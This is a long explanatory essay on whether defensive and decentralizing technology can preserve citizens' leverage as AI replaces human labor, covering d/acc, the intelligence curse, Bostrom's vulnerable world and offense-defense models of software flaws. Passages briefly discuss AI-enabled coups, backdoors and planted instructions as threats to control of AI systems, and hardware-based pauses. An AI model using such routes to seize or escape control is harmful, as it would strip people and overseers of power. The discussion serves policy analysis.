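# Defensive and decentralizing technology as protection for citizens' autonomy

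## Why work gives citizens leverage and what protective technology is

Defensive and decentralizing technologies are tools that make people harder to spy on, rob, coerce or cut off, without putting a central authority in charge of the protection. Examples include encrypted messaging, AI models that run on a person's own computer, methods for checking that a distant machine did a calculation correctly, and power or communication networks that keep working under attack. Engineers and activists have promoted such tools for decades, mostly for privacy. The best-known current program is d/acc, which comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

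Some writers now hope that these tools can also make up for at least some of the labor leverage people will lose if AI does their work instead. Labor leverage is the power people have over rulers and employers who need their work, taxes or military service, since people can withhold all of these. Governments and firms have had to take account of ordinary people partly because of this power.

### Three channels of leverage

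The events in Berlin in March 1920 are an unusually clear example of workers using their leverage. On the morning of March 13, a far-right naval brigade of about 5,000 men marched in and occupied the government district, and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The elected ministers had already left, after all but one of the generals they consulted advised against sending the army to stop the rebels. On his way out of the building, the government's press chief handed an official a call for a general strike.

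*The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*, a page in the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, describes what came next. By March 15, traffic in Berlin had stopped and electricity, gas and water had failed. The central bank refused to make payments to the putschists, who gave up on March 17. Another entry in the collection puts the number of strikers nationwide at more than 12 million and adds that the bureaucracy refused to carry out any of the new rulers' directives.

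Arnold Brecht, a Chancellery official, took the strike call to the press. In a memoir extract, *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), he recalled gathering up the Chancellery's metal stamps and walking out with them in his overcoat. Without the stamps, a decree looked bare and unofficial. He thought the coup collapsed in equal measure because it was a shallow venture, because workers resisted it and because most senior officials stayed loyal.

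Work gives people leverage first because they can stop doing it. They can strike together or quit individually, and firms that badly need a particular skill offer high pay and perks to keep the people who have it. This leverage matters because labor is such a large part of the economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that payments for labor have stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century. Wages also give people leverage as customers, who can boycott firms.

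A strike has force only while nobody else can do the strikers' jobs. In Berlin, the artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary on March 17 that volunteers, many of them students and schoolchildren, were keeping the electric light on in the western districts while her own working-class district was pitch dark. There were too few volunteers to save Kapp. AI that can run a power plant, a warehouse or an accounts department would be a much larger reserve of replacement labor and always available, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage for that reason. That leverage may not decline steadily. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in the remaining jobs could for a time be harder to replace than before.

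Taxes on wages are the second channel. Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, these taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker without children in 2025, the highest level since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). That figure counts income tax and social security contributions, less cash benefits. Taxes on profits raise much less. OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts corporate income tax at 11.9% of total tax revenue in 2023, on average, and personal and corporate income tax together at 36.4%. That leaves about 24.5% for personal income tax, before counting social security contributions.

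An employee whose employer deducts tax each month cannot easily refuse to pay it, so taxpayers' leverage comes mostly from the government's own interest. A state funded by taxes on wages gains from schools, courts, roads and a population healthy enough to work. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and soldiers. They also point out that tax collection depends on broad voluntary compliance, since no state can coerce everyone all the time.

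If AI systems produce most of the output, tax revenue will come from the firms that own or use them. Revenue might well go up, but the government would have less reason to care whether the average citizen is educated, healthy or content, and more reason to care about data centers and the companies that run them.

The third channel is the soldiers, police and officials through whom a ruler acts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress might bring, notes that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who run the state and hold off uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two restraints. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population that its security forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials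 can also refuse particular orders.

Such discretion does not always favor democracy. In 1920 the generals used it to avoid defending an elected government, although civil servants also used it to defeat the usurper. But it does force anyone who wants to rule to persuade many other people first.

Automation would remove much of that obligation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that leaders could replace military and government personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone, even in established democracies. If such a system had done Brecht's job, Kapp would have had his stamps. A ruler would still have to keep control of the machines, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists threats to that control, such as hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattack. But these threats come from rivals for power and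 give ordinary people nothing to bargain with. AI would also make surveillance cheaper and more accurate, so a state might detect and break up a protest before it grew.

Elections are not among the three channels because a vote does not depend on having a job. Kulveit and colleagues treat voting as an explicit form of control, and a society's reliance on human work as an implicit one that may matter more. They expect that elections could continue but matter less. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet seen a democracy whose government could do without its citizens' work altogether.

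### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this worry in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. They argue that once states and companies have AI that can replace human labor in general, they will lose their incentive to invest in people. They compare this to states that live on oil, where rulers gain little from educating citizens because their income comes from oil. Many such countries serve their people badly, though Norway and Oman, in different ways, are exceptions. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes people to pump, guard and administer. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions. They accept that cultures and institutions can resist an incentive for some time, and they suggest watching for government revenue that looks less like the OECD average and more like that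 of an oil state.

By late 2026 AI could do a substantial part of some paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out about a year earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for employees on everyday tasks at the research group Epoch AI. Both tests cover work done on a computer, which is only one part of most jobs, as *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) notes. Citizens therefore still have most of the leverage their work gives them,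 though this is changing quickly for remote work.

### The vocabulary of protective technology

The offense-defense balance is the cost of attacking something compared with the cost of protecting it. To take invented figures, if a burglar has to spend $10,000 on tools and time to get past a $100 lock, the balance favors the defender. A $10 gadget that opens the lock would shift the balance to the burglar. New technology can move the balance either way, sometimes for only one kind of attack.

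Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, is a standard example of technology that favors defense. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try when guessing, but adds almost no work for the user. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot read it or hand over its contents. An attacker will then usually look for an easier way in, such as stealing the phone or threatening its owner, so a strong cipher does not by itself keep a person safe.

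Decentralization means spreading control of a system over many independent parties so that no single one can shut it down or take it over. Email is decentralized because thousands of organizations run their own mail servers, and if one fails, the others keep working. Decentralization depends more on who controls the machines than on how many there are. A company with data centers on five continents can still turn off its service with one decision at headquarters.

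Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to change and control it, beyond those who made it. In the summary of The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine use "diffuse" to mean getting AI into the hands of regular people and, in the long run, giving everyone some control in the AI economy. Wide use alone is not enough, because millions of people can use a chatbot on terms that its owner may change overnight.

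The owner of a commercial model sets the terms on which people can use it. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from users of its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring, and automatically sends many queries on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. There are serious reasons for both rules, since people could misuse such a model to attack computer networks or build biological weapons. But users can only accept the rules or not use the models.

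An open-weight model is the main alternative. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them, so both dissidents and criminals can use the model more freely. Open-weight models are also usually weaker than closed ones. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

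Local-first software applies a similar idea to ordinary programs. It keeps the main copy of a user's data on the user's own devices and works without a server. Someone who writes in a local-first editor can still open the document after the company behind it has gone bankrupt, gone offline or closed the account. The user also takes on some of the company's tasks, such as keeping backups.

Resilient infrastructure is equipment for services such as power, water and communication that keeps working through an attack or shutdown, or recovers quickly from one. Household solar panels with a battery are a modern example. When Brecht telephoned his brother on March 13, 1920 to say that a call for a general strike had gone out, his brother said he would fill his bathtub with water. A private reserve like this helps a family hold out, whether or not it supports the strike. At the scale of a city, resilience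 can weaken workers' leverage, because a power grid that keeps running through sabotage may also keep running through a strike.

### Protection and provision

People want both protection and provision from those who hold power over them. Protection means that nobody watches, robs or coerces them, and provision means income, services and a say in decisions. The two often arrive together, but a tool that secures one may not secure the other.

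The strikers of 1920 used the leverage of a strike to seek both protection and provision, and won some of their demands but not all. The strike first protected them against an armed takeover by stopping Kapp. Once he had gone, the unions kept it up to press for provision. They wanted a say in the choice of ministers and the removal of the defense minister, Gustav Noske, who resigned on March 22. Workers in the Ruhr industrial region and parts of Berlin held out for more, and the government that the strike had just rescued sent the army against them.

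Protective technology serves the first aim much more directly. Encryption can keep a strike committee's messages from the police, but it cannot make an employer need the committee's members. A private phone also gives its owner no influence over the size of a welfare payment, which could matter a lot if most income came from the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that distributes the wealth produced by AI would gain economic leverage over its citizens, reversing the older relation in which taxpayers had leverage over the government.

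Protection can lead indirectly to provision. People who can organize unobserved may win concessions they could not win under surveillance, and people who control their own capable AI may be able to earn a living with it. How much provision either makes possible is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by tool. The following sections assess how well protective technology serves both protection and provision.

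## The case for defensive and decentralized technology, and its critics

Programmers argued that people should build their own protection long before many of them worried about AI replacing workers. In the early 1990s some of them gathered on a mailing list and called themselves cypherpunks. Eric Hughes, one of the founders, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that people could not expect governments or companies to grant them privacy out of goodwill. He argued that those who wanted it would have to write the software themselves and publish it for everyone to use. He defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal and to whom.

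Timothy May, another founder, expected encryption to change politics as well. His *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, first circulated in 1988, predicted that anonymous networks would alter governments' ability to tax people and control trade, much as printing had weakened the medieval guilds. If he was right, encryption would directly increase citizens' leverage by making it far easier to withhold taxes. May admitted that criminals would use the same tools and that some official objections would be valid, but he thought the tools would spread anyway.

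In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies of every kind relative to dangerous ones. The order of invention matters because a broad antiviral drug saves far more lives if it exists before someone engineers a virus than if it arrives ten years later. However, Bostrom's rule does not specify who should control the protective technologies, and a world government could follow it as readily as the members of a mailing list could.

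### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's d/acc combines Bostrom's rule with the cypherpunks' distrust of central authority. He presented it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He noted that even the world wars are dips in a long rise on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, so delaying progress by a decade would do great harm. But he thought that the direction of progress matters too, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right one.

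Buterin's fears about AI overlap with the worry that people will lose the leverage their labor gives them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, quotes the passages in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar methods would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He also expected robot armies to remove the check that human soldiers place on leaders, so that a dictator who lost his temper online at 11 PM could invade a neighboring country before midnight.

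Buterin bases his remedy on the claim that people can live under decentralized and democratic institutions when they can defend themselves easily. When attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. His main example is Switzerland, which was hard to invade but easy to trade with. One favorable case cannot show how often easy defense has produced freedom.

The program covers four domains. In the large-scale physical domain, defense means surviving war and disaster, for instance with resilient infrastructure. In biology, it means clean indoor air, early detection of new diseases and vaccines that many labs can make. Cyber defense protects computers, money and messages from people nearly everyone would call attackers, such as a thief emptying an account. Information defense deals with lies and manipulation, where people often disagree about who is attacking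 whom. One of Buterin's examples is Community Notes, which shows a correction to a post on the social network X only when users who usually disagree find it helpful.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin imagines these domains working together in a pandemic in 2042. After a software update, pocket testers can detect the new virus from a single breath. Medical facilities everywhere will soon have access to published instructions for making a vaccine. A man with an immune condition relies on an AI assistant that runs on his own device. It recommends only well-ventilated restaurants, based on air readings that thousands of people share under cryptographic protection. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Because filters paid for and installed years earlier have already slowed the virus, this is enough to bring new infections below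 one per case, and the pandemic disappears within two months.

Buterin argues that decentralizing technology without favoring defense may prevent rule by one faction, but leaves people at constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He thinks many enthusiasts for decentralized AI pay too little attention to these risks. Wide access to powerful models also doesn't protect humans as a group from the models.

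A central authority that runs the defense can itself become the danger. Buterin cites Covid as evidence. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, though this remains unproven. He also points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive rules provoked a political backlash. But Operation Warp Speed, a central US government program, helped bring vaccines to the public in under a year, which counts against his argument.

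Dropping acceleration means building defenses while trying to slow technology as a whole. Buterin objects that people would lose the benefits of progress and cheaters would get ahead. He grants that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far but doubts such restraint can last. Nielsen is more hopeful, since people have given up asbestos, ozone-destroying chemicals and other dangerous products even when whole industries profited from them. But most of those products had substitutes, and no army gained much by cheating, so they are a weak guide to AI. Buterin's followers may mind delay less than he does. When he asked them in online polls whether they would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years, large majorities chose delay.

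Beyond safety, Buterin hopes people will have both freedom from interference and the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. These two goals correspond roughly to protection and provision. He argues that the same tools often serve both, as when solar panels and batteries make a town more resilient and also supply cheap power.

### Use without control

Buterin turned to the concentration of power itself in *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay. He started from economies of scale, which often let an organization with twice a rival's resources make more than twice the progress. He had made a similar point about growth in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group that produces a podcast. If all AI projects grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay fixed, but if they grow faster than exponentially, a small lead widens.

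Suppose one firm is twice the size of another and both grow by 5% a year. After six years, the larger firm is still twice as large. But if each firm's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, with the smaller firm starting at 5% and the larger at 10%, then after six years the larger firm is about three times the size of the other, and the gap is widening faster each year.

Friction inside large organizations used to hold this process back, as did the spread of knowledge when employees changed jobs and rivals copied products. Buterin thinks automation reduces the friction, since a firm with few staff has few people to coordinate. Ideas now spread faster than ever, but companies can let many people use a product without giving them control over it. For example, a farmer who bought a tractor a century ago could take it apart and learn to make the pieces, while someone who subscribes to a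 chatbot receives only its answers.

He therefore wants governments to force diffusion in some cases. The European Union's rule that phones must have a standard charging port is a mild example. Jake Gold, a software engineer, proposes a much stronger mandate in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), where he asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support a law requiring every AI model that a company offers to the public to have open weights from the day of release. Gold expects this to slow the AI race. It might, since a company would earn less from a model that competitors could download at once. But the law would exempt models that companies keep for internal use, so a company could hold back its best systems, which would leave the public with less than it has now.

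Users can also take some control without a mandate. Adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow, means making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission. Ad blockers and cheap third-party printer ink are familiar examples. The method works best when the original product runs on something the user owns, because a company that runs its AI in its own data center can cut the connection.

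### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine build on d/acc but start from the leverage people get from their labor. They worked backwards from their goal of democratic institutions that stay close to the people they serve. They expect such institutions to decay once states no longer need their citizens, so people must have economic power of their own, which requires AI to diffuse widely. Wide diffusion puts dangerous abilities in many hands, so society needs defenses first. Their program is therefore to avert catastrophes, then diffuse AI, then democratize institutions.

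To avert catastrophes, Drago and Laine propose defenses such as wastewater monitoring, germ-killing ultraviolet light in ventilation systems, AI that rewrites insecure old software, and research on keeping AI systems under human control. They expect each defense to miss some attacks, so they rely on several layers. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. Many more would get through if one flaw defeated several layers at once. Some of the layers also involve watching people. Drago and Laine want sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, and tools that track purchases of dangerous biological materials.

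They put defense first because a frightened public will accept central control that it would otherwise reject, and the people who gain such control tend to keep it. They point to the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship gave Stalin his power and never withered away. They also cite a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global authority over the training of models above 1 billion parameters, a threshold low enough to cover systems smaller than the 2019 model GPT-2. Emergency powers do sometimes lapse, as most Covid restrictions did. But an engineered pandemic could bring on a permanent emergency, which gives anyone who values liberty a reason to care about defenses such as air filters.

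In the early phase of diffusion, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. Better interfaces would let people direct AI quickly, and easy customization would let a small firm build its own knowledge into a model. They hope this will prolong the period in which companies and states need people, and so preserve the leverage people get from their labor. In the late phase, when few people can compete with AI at work, they expect people to rely on owning and directing AI systems.

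The early phase needs time. In 2025, Drago and Laine extrapolated from existing trends that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. The Remote Labor Index measures something different, but the steep rise in its scores since then suggests that the period may be shorter than they hoped. Employers also have no reason to delay replacing a person with an agent if the agent alone does the job more cheaply than the person with an excellent tool.

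### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom later reached a conclusion that most advocates of decentralization reject. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He hypothesizes that continued progress will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, countries cannot reliably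 solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

One solution would be extremely far-reaching preventive policing. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI reviews the footage in real time and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He presents the tag as an extreme illustration and recognizes that a despot could misuse such a system. His conclusion is also conditional, because nobody knows whether any possible technology is so destructive that only such policing could prevent catastrophe.

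Buterin, Drago and Laine cite the freedom tag as a warning of where fear of technology can lead, and reply that the people running such a system would themselves be a danger. That is true, but it does not refute Bostrom, because surveillance could be very dangerous and still be the only thing preventing a worse disaster. To answer him, defenders of decentralization have to show that protective technology can arrive in time for the threats that matter. Bostrom's solution would also require the authority to stay benign indefinitely, and if AI had taken over most work, citizens could no longer threaten it with a strike.

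### Short timelines and the soft pause

Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay in the AI safety community. These critics argued that defensive technology is slow to build and superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, so accelerating good technology is not enough and governments must also slow the dangerous kind. In *d/acc: one year later*, he took up the challenge and asked which rules he would support if AI risk were high and superintelligence were near.

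He worried that rules written for current AI would not suit later AI. A failed California bill, SB-1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought a disaster would most likely come from the military, which governments tend to exempt from safety rules.

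His first proposal is legal liability, mainly for those who use AI, because they decide what it does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold the companies that build models or offer them as a service liable to some degree. More unusually, he suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing serious harm. This would give a hospital or power company a strong motive to secure its computers. But AI could cause harm too large for any company to pay for, such as a pandemic that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter companies from taking such risks.

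If liability were not enough, Buterin would want what he calls a soft pause, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would run only if the chip received fresh signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no ties to the military. The same signatures would unlock every device, so nobody could stop a rival's machines while keeping their own running.

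The design needs all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. This is a very centralized power for a program based on avoiding such powers, though nobody could use it to favor one side. The scheme would also take years to have much effect, because the chips now in data centers lack the mechanism. Buterin regards both proposals as stopgaps. He expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so people would have to use the time gained to build lasting defenses.

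### Whether AI favors attackers

More time would help little if AI inherently favors attack and concentration. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised this concern soon after the 2023 essay appeared. The commenter argued that manipulating people is a clear goal for an AI, which can try many messages and measure which ones work, while defending people is harder to define because the defender has to tell bad persuasion from good. The commenter also expected AI to give very large organizations an advantage, because copies of one system can work together without the conflicts that slow down large groups of people.

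Another reader pointed out that Buterin's examples of human success, such as the reduction of smog and acid rain, came years after the damage began. Repairing damage after it begins fails if the first serious mistake with AI is irreversible.

Buterin's replies are strongest on software, where he can point to programs that isolate untrusted code and to formal verification, which uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification. Both are improving, and AI reduces the work they require. Against manipulation, he cites Community Notes and similar tools, which correct public posts but do little for someone whom a chatbot persuades in private. On large organizations, he mostly concedes the point in *Balance of power* and asks governments to push the other way.

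Even cryptography needs constant upkeep. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve. The chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight, hinted at developments more serious than the breaking of a widely used encryption standard. New methods can restore the defender's advantage, but someone has to install them on billions of devices, and messages attackers have already recorded remain exposed.

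### Who pays

Many defensive technologies are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Clean air in a train station protects every passenger, so each passenger can hope somebody else will buy the filter. Nielsen pointed out that markets often undersupply safety for this reason. Buterin had written that pursuing profit would not lead to the right technologies, but he had not specified which changes to markets would.

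Decentralization makes the problem worse because a company can charge for a service that it controls, and d/acc aims to remove such points of control. In his 2025 essay, Buterin recommends new ways to allocate money for public goods, including quadratic funding, which favors projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. In the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. It would get $10,000 if 100 people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave $100.

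Buterin acknowledges that this method favors popular projects, while obscure software on which everyone depends may get nothing. When he proposed that people should also be able to pay to reduce a project's funding, many participants hated the idea, and he concluded that decentralized groups find it very hard to deal with harms. In his latest method, deep funding, human jurors compare two projects at a time. AI models then estimate the remaining comparisons, and the system gives more weight to the models that best match the jurors.

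These methods divide money but do not raise it. In the example above, the 100 donors together gave $100, and someone else had to add $9,900. Today that can be a rich foundation or a company. If wages fell, ordinary people would have less to give, and defensive technology would depend even more on the wealthy or the state. Drago and Laine want governments to pay, through programs modeled on Operation Warp Speed, even though they expect governments to lose interest in their citizens. Governments may keep paying for protection against pandemics longer than they pay for schools, because a pandemic also kills rulers and disrupts whatever they own.

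### The dispute over Plan C

In November 2026 Buterin and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in public about what careful people should do if the defenses are not ready in time. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* had criticized what he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that safety-minded AI companies should stop work and their employees resign, whatever competitors do. His first choice, Plan A, is a pause that all sides accept. His fallback, Plan C, is for the more careful companies to stay ahead of the others and use their lead to make AI safe. He thinks that urging only the careful companies to stop would damage the fallback while doing little to bring about the pause.

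Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar case in economic terms. Safety measures such as extra monitoring take money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead. If the leaders stopped, less careful companies would catch up and take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, opposes Alexander's conclusion but agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He considers this Alexander's best point.

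Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), claiming only medium confidence. As he summarizes Plan C, the careful companies race ahead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, work on its safety, and release it at the last moment before others catch up. Alexander once praised asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for everyone. Buterin applies Alexander's distinction to Plan C and considers it symmetric, since anyone who believes they are the good side can use the same reasoning to race.

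He also expects the plan to undermine itself. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he argues several companies might adopt it and come to see one another as threats. He adds that the leading companies' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and include no enforceable promises to the rest of the world. He would rather distribute defensive AI tools so that no organization has a decisive advantage. He also suggests physically dividing a powerful model's weights between countries so that no organization could easily obtain all of them.

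Alexander answers in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He repeats that he wants a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he sees no reason to demand that the better side surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he stays on Twitter so that worse people do not dominate it.

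Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the second competitor creates. In one of his own comparisons, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would still arrest the militia. The right comparison depends largely on whether a careful company makes the race faster or more dangerous. Alexander's cases fit best if its competitors would continue at the same speed without it.

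Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its research on more capable AI, move staff to safety and products, and resume if others do not follow. Alexander's objection is much weaker against this plan, because the company would not abandon the field for good. But Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its example was working, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

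Plan C also depends on the size of the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month for safety research when the time comes. That estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the careful company would have only a few weeks to ensure that the most dangerous AI yet built is safe.

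## Models of when attack or defense has the advantage

The programs of Buterin and of Drago and Laine can succeed only if people can protect themselves with fewer resources than it takes to attack them, or if new technology can make this possible. Scholars of war have studied the offense-defense balance since the 1970s, and part of their theory also applies to software and AI.

### From armies to computer networks

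Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, laid the foundations of offense-defense theory in 1978. He asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is well under a dollar, a small state can hold off a large one, and countries can arm themselves without setting off an arms race. Jervis also asked whether striking first gives a state an advantage. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns favored the defender, and millions of people died. Most European leaders had believed before 1914 that striking first would help them, because Bismarck's wars had been short and the winner had lost little.

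Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, expressed the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

Such ratios are hard to calculate for computer networks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions that estimates of an offensive operation's cost vary by a factor of a million. Many officials nevertheless assume that attackers have the advantage online.

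Slayton disputes the view that cyber operations always favor the offense in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), which studies Stuxnet, the US-Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Her International Security policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, puts the delay to Iran's nuclear program at less than three months. Much of the money went on intelligence, because the attackers had to learn how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges, and people seldom store such knowledge on a computer.

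Iran had a clear advantage by Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, but the attack went ahead. Slayton argues that neither side worried much about the cost because both valued the nuclear program at about $10 billion a year. A defender with a favorable ratio can therefore still be attacked if the attacker is rich and values the target highly enough.

The same is true of a citizen the state wants to watch, but cost matters much more when it wants to watch everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that better phone security raises the price of reading one person's messages from $1 to $1,000. A government would still pay that to read an opposition leader's messages, but reading those of 50 million people would now cost $50 billion instead of $50 million.

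Slayton also concludes that the balance of attack and defense can be stated only for particular opponents with particular goals, not for cyberspace as a whole. It depends largely on how well each organization manages complicated technology. A village clinic may run the same software and face the same criminals as a bank with overnight security staff, but the clinic is much easier to break into. Individuals are usually even worse off. Lohn lists their defenses as measures such as antivirus programs, two-factor login and encrypted messaging apps, while nation-states have large teams and some of the most advanced tools in the world.

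### When both sides grow stronger

AI will probably make attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to the balance as both sides invest more. They start from the idea that a ratio like Glaser and Kaufmann's can change as budgets grow. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because attackers can go around it, but doubling its length to cover the whole border much more than doubles the protection. France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940.

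Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the developers and users. Both sides search for flaws, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker can expect to find A and the defender D. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is A × (N − D) / N.

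If a program has 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five flaws, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. Finding more flaws therefore helps attackers at first, while the two sides are finding different ones, but eventually helps defenders because they miss so few.

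An average can obscure the danger, since one flaw is often enough to break in. As an illustration, a variation on the model gives the chance that an attack is possible at all. A program again has 10 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability q. The attacker alone finds a particular flaw with probability q(1 − q), and finds at least one that the defender misses with probability 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10. When the two sides differ in ability, q(1 − q) is replaced by the attacker's chance of finding the flaw times the defender's chance of missing it.

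| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender finds | Chance of a possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 50% | above 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 5% |

An attack is as likely to be possible when both sides find 90% of a program's flaws as when both find 10%. Defenders become fairly safe only when they find nearly every flaw, and the share they must find rises with the size of the program. If a program has 100 flaws instead of 10, the chance that an attack is possible is still 63% when both sides find 99% of them, and it falls below 10% only when both find 99.9%. This is a good reason to keep protective software small.

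These figures rest on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the discoveries of automated tools might overlap more than those of human searchers, which would favor the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same AI model with the same effort and find the same flaws, so the attacker knows of none that the defender has missed. An attacker with a secret model of a different kind would instead have the advantage.

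### Unequal access to AI

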